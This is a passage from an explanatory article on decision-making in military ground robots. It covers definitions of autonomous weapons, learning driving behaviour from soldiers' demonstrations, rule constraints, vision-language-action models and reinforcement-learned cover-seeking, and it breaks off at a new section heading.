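# Autonomous decision-making in military robots: learned tasks, automatic responses and human judgement

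## What a military robot can decide for itself

An uncrewed ground vehicle, or ground robot, is a land vehicle with no one aboard. A person may drive it over a data link, its own software may drive it, or the two may share the driving. Around 2017, American ground robots still worked under the direct supervision of dedicated controllers, on jobs such as removing explosives, according to an article by the U.S. Army. Stuart Young, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, wanted machines that could carry out an order without being told exactly how, because the radio would often fail against a well-equipped enemy and soldiers in a fight have no time to steer.

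Armies have since moved some way in that direction, but people still call very different machines "autonomous". Saying that a robot "decides" something means only that its software, rather than a person at that moment, chooses among several possible actions. It does not imply that the robot understands or intends anything.

### A supply run of 10 km

An ordinary job for a ground robot is to carry water, batteries and ammunition to a unit 10 km from the nearest place that trucks can safely reach, then bring back a wounded soldier. In this example, the robot loses its data link during the trip and an FPV drone attacks it. An FPV drone is a small drone, often explosive, whose pilot sees through its camera. The robot is unarmed but could be fitted with a weapon.

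The trip involves four kinds of decision. The most frequent is how to move, such as how far to turn, how fast to cross a rut, and which side of a fallen tree to pass. The second is how to carry out the task, which plays out over minutes and includes whether to follow the road or the tree line, where to wait, and when to give up on a blocked track. The third is how to react to danger, where the enemy sets the timing and the response may have to come within seconds. The fourth is whether to use force, and against what or whom, which arises only if the robot has a weapon.

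These kinds of decision overlap. Driving off the road to hide, for example, is both a movement and a reaction. Steering can also have high stakes, because a robot that shelters against the wall of a farmhouse may draw a drone strike onto the family inside.

The first decision is whether to send the robot at all. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen uses "mission autonomy" for decisions about what a system should do and within which constraints, and assigns those decisions to people, often a great many. He uses "platform autonomy" for what the machine then does on its own within those constraints.

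### Steering, triggers, goals and training

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot continuously over a data link. The operator makes every decision, and the software does little more than turn stick movements into wheel movements. Each robot requires one person's full attention and a link that holds for the whole 10 km. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing (false signals) among the possible causes of failure, according to a review by Human Rights Watch (2023).

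An automatic response is a reaction that a set trigger starts without an operator's approval at that moment. Soldiers have long used such responses. *Le militaire et l'intelligence artificielle*, a French text from Theatrum Belli, includes a tank's thermostat, an aircraft's autopilot and a mine that explodes when a vehicle passes among those the military commonly accepts. An automatic response can be both simple and lethal, since a basic mine kills without a computer. Naval guns such as the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, which date from the 1970s, are more complex. Schraagen explains that once sailors switch them on, they search for, track and fire at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits that the operators have set. They will also fire at a friendly object within those limits.

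Autonomy means that the robot chooses how to reach a goal, within limits that people have set. Gérard de Boisboissel, a French researcher on military robots, gives the example of a robot lawn mower, whose owner knows that it will mow the lawn but not what path it will take. Similarly, Ganascia (2018), in *La révolution de l’Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie*, found that engineers increasingly use the word "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour turns out to be both unpredictable and effective.

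On the supply run, the robot's path may matter more than anything else, because two routes to the position can differ entirely in who sees the robot on the way. An officer who lets the software choose the path therefore takes a risk that the owner of the mower doesn't, since the path hardly matters on a lawn.

Perrot (2026) further distinguishes operational autonomy, in which a robot adapts its actions to its surroundings, from decisional autonomy, in which it acts without asking for human consent. Steering round a crater while an operator watches requires only operational autonomy. Continuing to its position after the link to the operator has failed requires decisional autonomy as well. The distinction is useful, but decisional autonomy covers both grave and trivial choices, so it is still necessary to ask what the robot is deciding.

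A system learns a behaviour when it derives it from examples or from trial and error, rather than from a rule that an engineer writes out, such as "stop if an obstacle is nearer than two metres". Autonomy depends on who chooses, not on where the behaviour came from, so a system can have either without the other. For example, a robot mower can pick its path without any learning, and an automatic response can use a trained detector.

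Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. The policy is often a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many numbers that training adjusts. In symbols, *a* = π(*s*), where *s* is what the robot senses at one moment, *a* is the action and π is the policy. The software applies the policy repeatedly as the robot drives.

Learning by trial and error also needs a measure of success. A reward function provides it as a numerical score for how good an outcome is. In an invented example, a designer subtracts 1 point for every second in the enemy's view and 0.05 points for every second of travel. On one stretch of the supply run, the road takes 300 seconds, 40 of them in view, and loses 55 points. The tree line takes 720 seconds, only 5 of them in view, and loses 41, so training favours the tree line. If the robot is carrying a bleeding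 soldier, the designer might double the time penalty to 0.1 points per second. The road then loses 70 points and the tree line 77, so training favours the road. By changing that one number, the designer has weighed the soldier's lost minutes against the chance of a hit.

That score also leaves out the difference between cover, which stops enemy fire, and concealment, which only stops the enemy from seeing. A ditch or a thick wall can give cover, but a hedge or a bank of smoke gives only concealment. If the designer counts only seconds in view, a robot behind a hedge scores as well as one behind a wall.

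### Driving alone and shooting alone

Specialists disagree about how much a machine must do to count as autonomous. NATO's terminology database, which Schraagen quotes, requires a system to work toward desired goals without outside intervention, within programmed parameters, and on the basis of acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of the situation. The human-factors researcher David Kaber proposed a stricter definition in 2018, under which an autonomous agent can sustain itself in its surroundings, can work without help, and is free to define its own goals. Neither the naval guns nor the lawn mower meets Kaber's definition, because neither defines its own goals. Schraagen concludes that present weapons have at most "bounded autonomy", within bounds that people set.

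Definitions for weapons are usually narrower and depend on who or what selects the target. Under US policy, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can pick targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the GGE on LAWS) arrived at similar language. Their provisional *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that in November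 the convention's member states agreed to spend two years working out an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that a system that uses AI only to navigate is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains. The supply robot could therefore drive all 10 km with no human help and still not be an autonomous weapon. A gun whose software picks the targets would be one, even if a person steered the robot carrying it.

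In practice, the line between human and machine decisions can be hard to find. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, citing an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that human operators directed the drone towards the station, and that its software then selected the object to hit, apparently the propane tanks.

Schraagen would lean towards saying that people selected the target in a case like that, because someone has to program the parameters that any target must meet. He thinks the gap between naming one target and naming a class of targets is smaller than others claim. The chair of a UN expert session in September 2026 gave the opposite reading. According to the UN transcript, the chair explained that a system still falls under the description when people set only a category and the system determines which objects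 within it to engage. The chair's reading seems better on the narrow question of who decides at the moment of attack, but Schraagen has a point about responsibility, since whoever sets the category has to answer for it.

"Can decide" may refer to ability or to permission. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission by themselves. In 2023, however, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. Under different orders, the same drone would fall into another category of weapon.

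### Three meanings of "replacing" a soldier

People who say that a robot replaces a soldier may mean that the soldier leaves the dangerous place, stops operating the controls, or stops judging what should be done.

Teleoperation moves the driver to a safer place but leaves the decisions with them. The driver sits in a cellar some kilometres back, makes every turn, and breaks off the run if it begins to look senseless. An army can therefore get people off a deadly road without handing any decision to software, so the argument that robots save soldiers' lives is not by itself an argument for autonomy. It can become one where the link between driver and robot often fails, because the army may then have to choose between a robot that acts without its operator and a soldier who makes the trip in person.

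People who no longer control a vehicle may still be exposed to danger. A wounded soldier carried home on a vehicle that nobody aboard is steering still faces all the danger of the journey. An officer who sets the destination, puts a village off limits and lets the software drive has handed over the controls but still exercises most of the judgement.

One person can also operate the controls while another makes the judgements. Schraagen points out that in American drone operations over Afghanistan, pilots flew the aircraft remotely while other people designated the targets, a process that may occupy hundreds of people for months. Changes in military procedure can also alter people's part in a decision, even when they stay where they are. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes an expected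 change from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that human judgement can come before the weapon is launched, as long as an accountable person authorises the force, because even conventional weapons never had continuous oversight. This works for an artillery shell, which lands within a minute or so, but is harder to apply as the interval grows. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the original approval covers searching for each one separately. A 10 km supply run leaves at least as much time for the facts to change.

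### Who could decide what on the supply run

Delegation means that a person hands the robot a decision, or a series of decisions, and stays responsible for having done so. The table lists each decision in the trip and who could make it. Rules of engagement are the orders on when, where, how and against whom soldiers may use force.

| Moment | Decision | Kind | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
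| Before departure | Whether the supplies are worth the risk | The mission itself | The commander |
| Before departure | Which areas the robot must avoid, and when it must turn back | Limits on the mission | The commander, with the operator's advice |
| Under way | Steering, speed, obstacles | Movement | The operator by teleoperation, or the software |
| Under way | Road or tree line, and where to wait | Task | The commander in advance, the operator, or a policy |
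| The link fails | Go on, wait or turn back | Task | The commander in advance, or the software |
| At the position | Whether the wounded soldier can stand the journey | The mission itself | A medic or the soldiers there |
| The drone attacks | Stop, speed up, or make for cover or concealment | Danger | The operator if the link holds; otherwise an automatic response or a policy |
| The drone attacks an armed robot | Whether to fire at the drone | Force | The operator, or weapon software within limits that people have set |
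| A person appears near an armed robot | Whether to fire at the person | Force | The operator, under the rules of engagement; software could do it technically |

If the link is lost, the operator can no longer take part in any of the decisions in the table. The soldiers at the position can still decide about the wounded man, but on the road the robot has only the commander's earlier orders and its own software to rely on. If the drone arrives while the robot is on the road without a link, nobody can approve the robot's response.

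If an unarmed robot reacts badly, the worst outcome is the loss of the vehicle and whoever is on it or close by. An armed robot also raises the question of what its gun may do unattended. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive, in the edition before the 2023 reissue, required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not, after losing communications, select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that appeared after the link was lost would be such a target. The same edition let weapons choose their own targets, though never people, to stop sudden attacks on crewed vehicles and installations, but only under human supervision, which a robot that has lost its link does not have.

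## Learning a task from a soldier's demonstration

In the supply-run example, a designer had to decide how many points to deduct for each second in the enemy's view. Few soldiers could express their own judgement as such a number, and nobody has time to rewrite software during an operation. But most soldiers can drive, and their driving shows some of what they care about. If a soldier steers a robot behind the houses even though the street is shorter, the soldier presumably sees some drawback to the street.

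Inverse optimal control, also called inverse reinforcement learning, treats such driving as examples of good behaviour and searches for a reward function under which they would score well. This reverses learning by trial and error, which starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. The robot can then use the function to plan its own routes, including in places where nobody has driven it.

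*Robot navigation from human demonstration* (Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment, 2019) describes an attempt to teach a small wheeled robot by demonstration. Wigness and Rogers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, and Navarro-Serment at Carnegie Mellon University. The field has moved on since the team presented its first results in 2018, but the method is still a good starting point because about ten numbers determine each of the two main behaviours.

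Behavioural cloning is a more direct way to imitate a driver. The software learns which action the driver took in which situation, without using a reward function. Wigness and colleagues preferred to learn rewards, which are more compact and carry over better to new places. For example, a high score for ground near walls may still be useful in the next village, where a habit of turning left after the third house would not be.

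### From a driven route to a set of weights

First, a person drives the robot, a Clearpath Husky, to a destination by remote control, in the way they want it to learn. Along the way, a laser scanner detects obstacles and a trained classifier labels the pixels of the camera image as road, grass and so on. The software projects these labels onto a map of the ground divided into square cells, and gives each cell the most common label among the pixels that fall on it.

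This gives a separate yes-or-no map for each feature, showing, for example, which cells contain grass. These maps don't show how close a cell is to a feature, so the team added blurred copies in which cells closer to the feature have higher values. With a blurred map of grass, the software can favour the strip of road beside the verge over the middle of the road.

The reward for being in a cell is a weighted sum of its features:

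R(*s*) = θ₁φ₁(*s*) + θ₂φ₂(*s*) + … + θₙφₙ(*s*)

Here *s* is the cell, each φ is the value of one feature in that cell, and each θ is that feature's weight, which the software has to find. The reward for a path is the sum of its cells' rewards, so it depends only on the total of each feature along the path. Researchers call these totals the path's feature counts.

Many sets of weights would make the demonstrated path look good. If every weight is zero, for instance, all paths tie for best. To choose among them, the team used the principle of maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues had applied to this problem in 2008. It treats the driver as someone who tends to choose better paths but does not always do so. The probability of a path rises exponentially with its reward:

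P(path) ∝ exp(R(path))

This assumes nothing about the driver's preferences beyond what the feature counts show, and Wigness and colleagues credit it with letting them work from very few examples. The software then improves the weights in small steps:

new θ = old θ + η × (demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts)

The expected counts are averages over all paths, weighted by each path's current probability, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If the person drove beside walls more than the current weights predict, the weight for walls goes up.

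Suppose a robot can reach a house by three routes, each ten cells long, and the ground is of three types: road, grass, and the strip beside a wall. A soldier drives the robot behind the houses.

| Route | Road | Grass | Beside a wall | Probability at the start | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the street | 10 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 1% |
| Across the field | 2 | 8 | 0 | 33% | 4% |
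| Behind the houses | 2 | 2 | 6 | 33% | 95% |

With all weights at zero, the three routes are equally likely, so the expected counts are 4.67 cells of road, 3.33 of grass and 2 beside a wall. The soldier's counts were 2, 2 and 6, so the differences are −2.67, −1.33 and +4. With η at 0.1, the new weights are −0.27 for road, −0.13 for grass and +0.40 for the wall. The street now scores −2.67, the field −1.6 and the route behind the houses +1.6, which gives the probabilities in the last column. In the next step the differences shrink to −0.11, −0.21 and +0.31, because the weights already predict most of what the soldier did.

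Grass ended up with a negative weight although the soldier drove over some of it, because the field route contained much more. Without the field route, the expected count for grass would have been 1, and the same drive would have raised its weight. The preferences the software infers therefore depend partly on which other routes it treats as available to the soldier. If a minefield blocked the field but was missing from the map, the software would wrongly infer that the soldier made the detour to avoid grass.

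### Driving at the road edge and driving out of sight

The team first taught the robot to stay on the road but close to the grass, where a small robot is out of the way of larger vehicles. They recorded six demonstrations at a road junction in a wooded area. About two months later, they tested the robot there over roughly twice the distance. They also tested it between nine pairs of points in a training facility that resembles a village. Most routes in the study were 60 to 250 m long.

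They compared the learned planner with a baseline planner that looked for an efficient route around obstacles and ignored the terrain labels. A person also drove each route in the desired manner, and the team measured how far each planner's path strayed from the person's. Their measure, the modified Hausdorff distance, takes every recorded point on the robot's path, finds the nearest point on the human's path, and averages those distances:

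h(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ min d(*a*, *b*)

A is the set of points *a* on the robot's path, |A| is the number of those points, and the minimum is taken over the points *b* on the human's path B. A lower distance is better. If a robot's path had four recorded points, lying 0, 1, 1 and 2 m from the human's path, the distance would be 1 m.

| Behaviour | Demonstrations | Where tested | Baseline, mean distance | Learned, mean distance |
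|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road edge | 6 | Original junction | 4.1 m | 3.0 m |
| Road edge | 6 | Village, average of nine sites | 3.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Covert | 4 | Village, one site | 5.2 m | 1.4 m |
| Road edge, avoiding danger zones | 12 | Village, average of three sites | 1.3 m | 1.2 m |

At the road edge, the learned planner came closer to the human's path than the baseline did at eight of the nine village sites. At the ninth it did worse, 4.2 m against the baseline's 3.2 m, and in one run the robot left the road. The team suspected that the road there was too narrow and had too little grass beside it for the learned weights to work.

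The covert behaviour was more improvised. In the last few hours of the field tests, the team recorded four new demonstrations that kept the robot close to buildings and out of open areas such as roads, retrained the weights, and ran the robot at a site away from the training area. On average, the learned path was 1.4 m from the human's path, while the baseline's was 5.2 m from it. In the road-edge test, the two planners had differed by only 0.4 m between the same two points, so the new demonstrations had clearly changed how the robot moved.

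The team later moved the training onto the robot itself. An operator who disliked what the robot was doing could squeeze two triggers on a game controller and drive it to demonstrate a correction, and the software then retrained for at most 30 seconds. When training started from random weights, the robot still drove onto the grass after three demonstrations of following the road edge, but kept to the road after a fourth. Two more demonstrations taught it to go round danger zones that people had marked on its map.

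This is impressive for a soldier with a new task and an afternoon to prepare, but the distances are weaker evidence than they look. In every trial, a person drove the route first, which filled in the map that the planners then used, so the robot never had to navigate unmapped ground. Satellite positioning was also off by as much as 2 or 3 m near buildings. The team corrected for this by lining up the starting points, but differences of a few tenths of a metre probably mean little.

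The average can also hide a brief but serious failure. In the danger-zone test, where the zones represented the blast areas of explosive devices, the baseline had no information about the zones and drove into one during one run. Its mean distance at that site was still only 16 cm worse than the learned planner's. Similarly, a covert robot could follow a soldier's path exactly for 190 recorded points and spend the other 10 in the middle of a square, 20 m from the path. Its mean distance would be 1 m, better than that of the robot in the experiment.

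### The reason for the route

In the experiment on covert driving, the team measured whether the robot drove where a person had driven. The person's path counted as covert because the person had intended it to be. Nobody was looking for the robot, so the experiment did not test whether an enemy at a particular window would have seen it.

The software's features for the task were obstacles, road and grass, along with blurred versions of each. It could learn that ground close to an obstacle is good and open road is bad, but not that the soldier chose the north side of a building because the enemy was to the south, since the enemy's position was not among the features. If the enemy moves to the north, a robot using the same weights will still prefer the same wall. It can also end up keeping close to the front of a building, in plain view.

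The team described the buildings as "cover", but the learned weights do not distinguish cover from concealment, because a laser scanner can register both a hedge and a wall as obstacles. The score in the supply-run example does not distinguish them either.

Some of this is fixable. In an interview for *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for Soldiers* (Brady, 2018), Wigness suggested adding information about areas that an adversary can probably see, or areas with reliable communication. This could work the same way as the danger zones: someone would draw the area on the map, it would become another feature, and the demonstrations would determine its weight. The robot would then depend on how good and how recent that person's information was.

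A related difficulty arises even when the driver's reason is on the map. Soldiers standing next to the Husky can see over it, and they may have studied the village beforehand, whereas the robot's cameras are close to the ground. A driver may therefore turn early to avoid something that the robot cannot yet detect. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) compared software that learned from an expert who saw a whole maze with software whose expert saw only part of it. Learning from the expert with the full view lowered the reward that the learned policy earned by 57% when the software had no memory of earlier observations, and by 18% when it had some.

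### Ground that the soldier never crossed

A few demonstrations will leave out much of what the robot later meets. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) shows this problem in a simulated village with asphalt, grass and mud. A person drove the robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. The demonstrated and expected counts for mud were then both zero, so the update never changed mud's reward weight from its starting value of zero. Asphalt ended at +0.57 and grass at −0.30, which left mud rated above grass.

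The software had therefore ranked mud above grass without any evidence about mud. In three test scenarios, the robot spent 31%, 17% and 90% of its route in the mud.

Ellis and colleagues' remedy was to track how uncertain each terrain's weight remained after the demonstrations. They allowed each terrain one of four weights, which makes 64 combinations, and calculated how probable each combination was given the human's driving. If a terrain's weight is still almost completely uncertain, the software uses the worst value. Otherwise it uses the average. In the tests, the average was enough to rank mud below grass, and the robot's time in the mud fell to 21% in the first scenario and to zero in the other two. When the researchers also supplied a prior preference among the terrains, the time in the first scenario fell to 6%.

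However, caution led to a longer route in the second scenario, where avoiding mud added more than 60% to the distance. That doesn't matter in a simulation, but on a supply run it could mean several more minutes in view of drones, and mud might be the lesser risk. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. With a slightly more cautious setting, one version would have given grass the same worst weight as mud, because the driver had avoided grass too.

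These tests were also easier than real conditions in one respect, because the simulator gave the robot perfect labels, including one for mud. A real classifier may mislabel wet mud as road. If it has no label for something, such as a wire stretched between two trees, the robot has no weight for it and therefore no measure of uncertainty about that weight.

### Adding rules to the examples

Demonstrators also make mistakes. The method that Wigness and colleagues used assumes that the person drives optimally, apart from some random error. If the person makes the same careless mistake every time, the software will treat it as a preference.

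Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin, a co-author of Djeumou and colleagues' paper, worked with the Army laboratory on giving the software part of the task in advance. In one of their simulations, a person drove a Clearpath Warthog, a larger wheeled robot, through a village ten times. The driver was supposed to prefer road, then grass, then gravel, but the vehicle often crossed gravel. The researchers' scoring deducted 30 points for each cell of gravel and 2 for each cell of grass.

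To correct for this, the team added one rule, "no gravel until the goal", and required the learned policy to satisfy it with a probability of at least 0.9. They wrote it in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until":

¬gravel **U** goal

The sign ¬ means "not" and **U** means "until". Temporal logic can also express an order of events, such as checking several places in a given sequence, which is hard to capture with a score for each cell.

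The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first computes a policy that scores well with the current weights and satisfies the rule. It then compares that policy's feature counts with the human's and adjusts the weights, much as in the example with the three routes. The policy learned with the rule reached one of the goal points and stayed off the gravel, whereas the policy learned from the ten drives alone did not avoid the gravel. The simulated robot could see only four cells in any direction and misread the terrain one time in ten, which made the task harder than driving with a complete map.

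Another of their tests is closer to covert movement than the Army's field experiment was, because it includes someone to hide from. In a grid game called Avoid, the software must reach an exit while two other players move along routes it does not know, and it can see them only when they are near. The rule required a probability above 0.98 of staying undetected until the exit. The software learned an optimal policy with the rule but failed to learn the task without it. In that case it seemed to concentrate on avoiding the other players, which in a supply robot would mean staying hidden without delivering the water.

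This method does not guarantee that the robot will follow a rule. A required probability of 0.9 permits a violation in one run out of ten, and if the algorithm cannot reach that threshold, it accepts a penalty and uses the best policy it has found. That is reasonable for a rule about gravel, but a commander who puts a schoolyard off limits will want a rule that the learned score cannot outweigh. The method also requires a known model of how the robot moves and how often its sensors err, which a robot in unfamiliar terrain may not have.

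In the U.S. Army's *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (2020), Craig Lennon, an Army researcher and another of the paper's co-authors, described how soldiers might use such a system. In his example, a robot already has a procedure for crossing a danger area but has never crossed a river with its current load. During rehearsal, a soldier finds a river in a friendly area and teleoperates the loaded robot across, repeating the crossing until the system can give assurance that it has learned to cross safely while still following the procedure. The robot then crosses by itself during the mission.

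This scenario illustrated the purpose of the research and did not describe an actual test. The Army planned trials on a real Warthog by mid-2022, but the robot results in the 2023 paper come from simulation. The scenario divides the work sensibly. The procedure provides the rule, and the soldier supplies what no rule-writer could have known, such as how this robot handles with this load. The hard part is assuring that what the robot learned will work on the mission. The river there may be faster or have a softer bed than the one in the friendly area, and repeating the rehearsal in the same place will not reveal that.

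Writing the rules requires a specialist. More recent research, such as *ILCL* (2025), tries to learn time-ordered constraints from the demonstrations instead. Soldiers would then not need to write the logic, but the robot could again learn a demonstrator's bad habit as a rule.

### From a spoken order to movement

In the systems described so far, people chose the features and the software found the weights. A vision-language-action model removes much of that structure, so nobody has to decide beforehand that grass, for example, should be a feature. According to Flaherty in *Swarm control*, the model takes in video of the robot's surroundings and an instruction in ordinary words, and directly outputs commands for the robot to carry out.

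Researchers first used these models mostly for robot arms. Earlier navigation systems joined separate models together. LM-Nav, for example, used the language model GPT-3 to pick the landmarks out of a written instruction and an image model to find them in the camera's view. *Green for Go, Red for No* (2026) describes newer models that vary in how much of the work a single network does. NaVILA first produces an intermediate instruction in words that includes spatial information, then turns it into movement. OmniVLA accepts a destination as text, an image, a position, or a combination of these.

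Off-road terrain is an obvious place to try multimodal language models, since detailed maps are lacking and the ground varies too much for a short list of labels. *Visual Prompt Based Reasoning for Offroad Mapping using Multimodal LLMs* (2026) makes this case, but its statement that such models had not yet been used for navigation was out of date. NaVILA, OmniVLA and *VAMOS* (2025) had already used them to steer robots.

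A large network takes time to process each image, so a vehicle that waits for it may be reacting to ground it has already crossed. If the vehicle reuses an earlier answer instead, its motion may have changed since. *FastRoverVLA* (Zhao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a stored sequence of speeds and curvatures. At each update, the software adjusts the sequence to the vehicle's measured motion, works out the resulting path, carries out the current action and moves on to the next. It therefore needs the large model less often.

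Armies are now trying the approach on vehicles. In August 2025 the U.S. Army gave Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI agreements worth about $15.5 million in total (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). Each company was to fit its self-driving system to the Army's light infantry vehicles and deliver prototypes for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026.

Of the three, only Scout AI has built its product, Fury, around vision-language-action models. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives the example of a commander telling Fury to "find the red vehicle" and leaving it to work out how, including whether to send a drone ahead to look. In February 2026 Scout AI (2026) released a film of Fury directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. The commander entered an objective, Fury drew up a plan, and the commander approved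 it. Fury then gave each machine its task in ordinary language and changed the tasks as the situation developed.

Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did the planning, and models with around 10 billion ran on the ground vehicle and the drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which destroyed an unarmed truck. Jacobs writes that this happened without real-time human intervention, while Scout AI stresses that a human operator stayed in the loop to supervise. The two accounts are compatible if the commander approved the plan and then watched.

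The demonstration shows that one order can set a mixed group of machines in motion, but it gives little idea of how often that works. Wigness and colleagues reported poor results at one site along with good results at others, whereas Scout AI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or failures. Scout AI (2026) announced in April that it had raised $100 million, but Jacobs reports that the company estimated Fury needed at least another year of development before it would be ready for deployment.

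These models still learn partly by imitation. Scout AI's undated web page *Multi-Domain Embodied AI* describes their training data as human imitation and simulation. Broad training probably helps with unfamiliar ground, because a model that has seen thousands of pictures of mud does not start from a weight of zero. It helps less with learning the soldier's reasons. If a driver avoided a street because of a radio warning that morning, the camera recorded only the robot turning away from an empty street.

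Mistakes may also be harder to trace. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, thinks the United States has to use AI in defence to stay competitive, but Jacobs reports that he worries about how hard it is to verify that such models behave reliably. When the Army's small robot drove onto the grass after three demonstrations, an engineer could have looked up the weights for grass and seen that they were too high, whereas a model with 10 billion parameters has no individual weights for grass to check.

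## Learning to take cover by trial and error

A soldier can show a robot a good route by driving it a few times. Hiding is harder to demonstrate because the right spot depends on where the enemy is, so the examples would have to include many enemy positions in many places. Learning by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, doesn't need examples. The software tries actions, receives a score for the results, and changes its policy to make actions that led to high scores more likely.

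The software searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

π* = arg max E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. E means the average over many attempts, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one.

The first attempts are close to random, and most fail. Learning can take millions of steps, and a real robot would not survive that many mistakes under fire, so researchers do most of this training in simulators.

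### Hiding from one stationary opponent

Aris, Ustun and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to Take Cover on Geo-Specific Terrains via Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated soldiers to hide from a stationary opponent. The Army Research Laboratory partly funded their work at the University of Southern California (USC). They wanted better characters for military training simulations, not software for robots. Their simulator, RIDE, contained drone scans of the USC campus and Catalina Island. Each attempt placed the soldier and the opponent in a square of 16 by 16 units.

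The simulator sent out rays from the soldier's position, like the beams of a laser scanner, and reported how far each ray travelled and whether it hit the opponent, the terrain or nothing. The soldier also received the opponent's position relative to its own, but no picture of its surroundings. At each step it chose one of seven actions: do nothing, move forward, back, left or right, or turn left or right.

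The simulated soldier counted as being in cover once more than 88% of the sampled points on its body were hidden from the opponent. It failed if it did not reach cover within 5,000 steps.

For a success, the soldier received 5 + 5X points, where X is the share of the 5,000 steps still left. Each step also cost 1/5,000 of a point. A soldier that hid at step 1,000 had 80% of its steps left, so it scored 5 + 4 − 0.2 = 8.8. At step 4,000 it would have scored 5 + 1 − 0.8 = 5.2. In general, hiding at step *t* earns

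10 − 6*t*/5,000

points, while never hiding earns −1. Even a last-moment success is worth about 4 points, so the soldier gains a lot by hiding at all and somewhat more by hurrying.

The attempt ended as soon as the soldier was hidden, so the penalty for time was in effect also a penalty for being in view. But the soldier could fail only by running out of time. A dash straight past the opponent brought no greater penalty than an equally long dash away from them. The soldier also never had to stay hidden or go anywhere after reaching cover.

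Training began in one area. Whenever the average score reached 8, which corresponds to hiding by about step 1,670, the number of areas doubled, up to 192 on the campus and 152 on Catalina. Results in unseen areas improved until the soldier was training in about 16 areas, then levelled off. Results also depended heavily on which 16 areas were used. In a later comparison without the gradual increase in areas, soldiers trained on one set of 16 typically took 1,470 steps to hide, while those trained on another set took 3,140. The team did not determine what makes an area good for training.

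### Comparing the soldiers with a person

A person did the same task twice, once with an ordinary camera view and once seeing only the rays. The table gives the success rate and the median number of steps in areas where the soldiers had not trained.

| Who was hiding | Campus, 34 unseen areas | Catalina, 15 unseen areas |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the campus | 83%, 932 steps | 80%, 2,294 steps |
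| Trained on Catalina | 72%, 1,481 steps | 91%, 819 steps |
| Campus first, then Catalina | 71%, 1,093 steps | 99%, 648 steps |
| Catalina first, then campus | 82%, 895 steps | 56%, 3,396 steps |
| Person, rays only | 97%, 715 steps | 100%, 536 steps |
| Person, camera view | 100%, 389 steps | 100%, 510 steps |

Aris and colleagues concluded that the soldiers reached human level on the terrain they had trained on, provided the person had the same information. This is roughly true for speed. In the campus training areas, the campus-trained soldier was faster than the person, with a median of 1,092 steps against 1,455.

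The trained soldiers' reliability was mostly below human level. In unseen areas, the campus-trained soldier failed 17% of the time and the person 3%. On Catalina, the local soldier failed 9% of the time and the person never did. The person with rays succeeded more often than every trained soldier on every set of areas, including the training areas. Only the 99% success rate on Catalina, from the soldier that had trained on the campus first, deserves to be called human-level.

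Only one person took the test and there were few unseen areas, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, reliability matters more than the median for hiding, because the median shows little about the worst attempts. A soldier who fails to find cover quickly in one attempt out of six is in serious danger on that attempt.

The soldiers also performed worse when moved to a new location. On Catalina, the campus-trained soldier still succeeded 80% of the time but needed nearly three times as many steps as the one trained there. Retraining it for Catalina took 2.2 million training steps to reach its best performance, against 4.3 million from scratch. Earlier training didn't help the Catalina soldier, which needed 6.8 million steps to adapt to the campus, where a new soldier needed 5.8 million. It also lost some of what it had learned before, and its success rate on unseen parts of Catalina fell from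 91% to 56%. The team suggested that training on both places together might avoid this, but a unit that retrains its robots for each new sector should not assume that they can still handle the previous one.

### From small steps to waypoints

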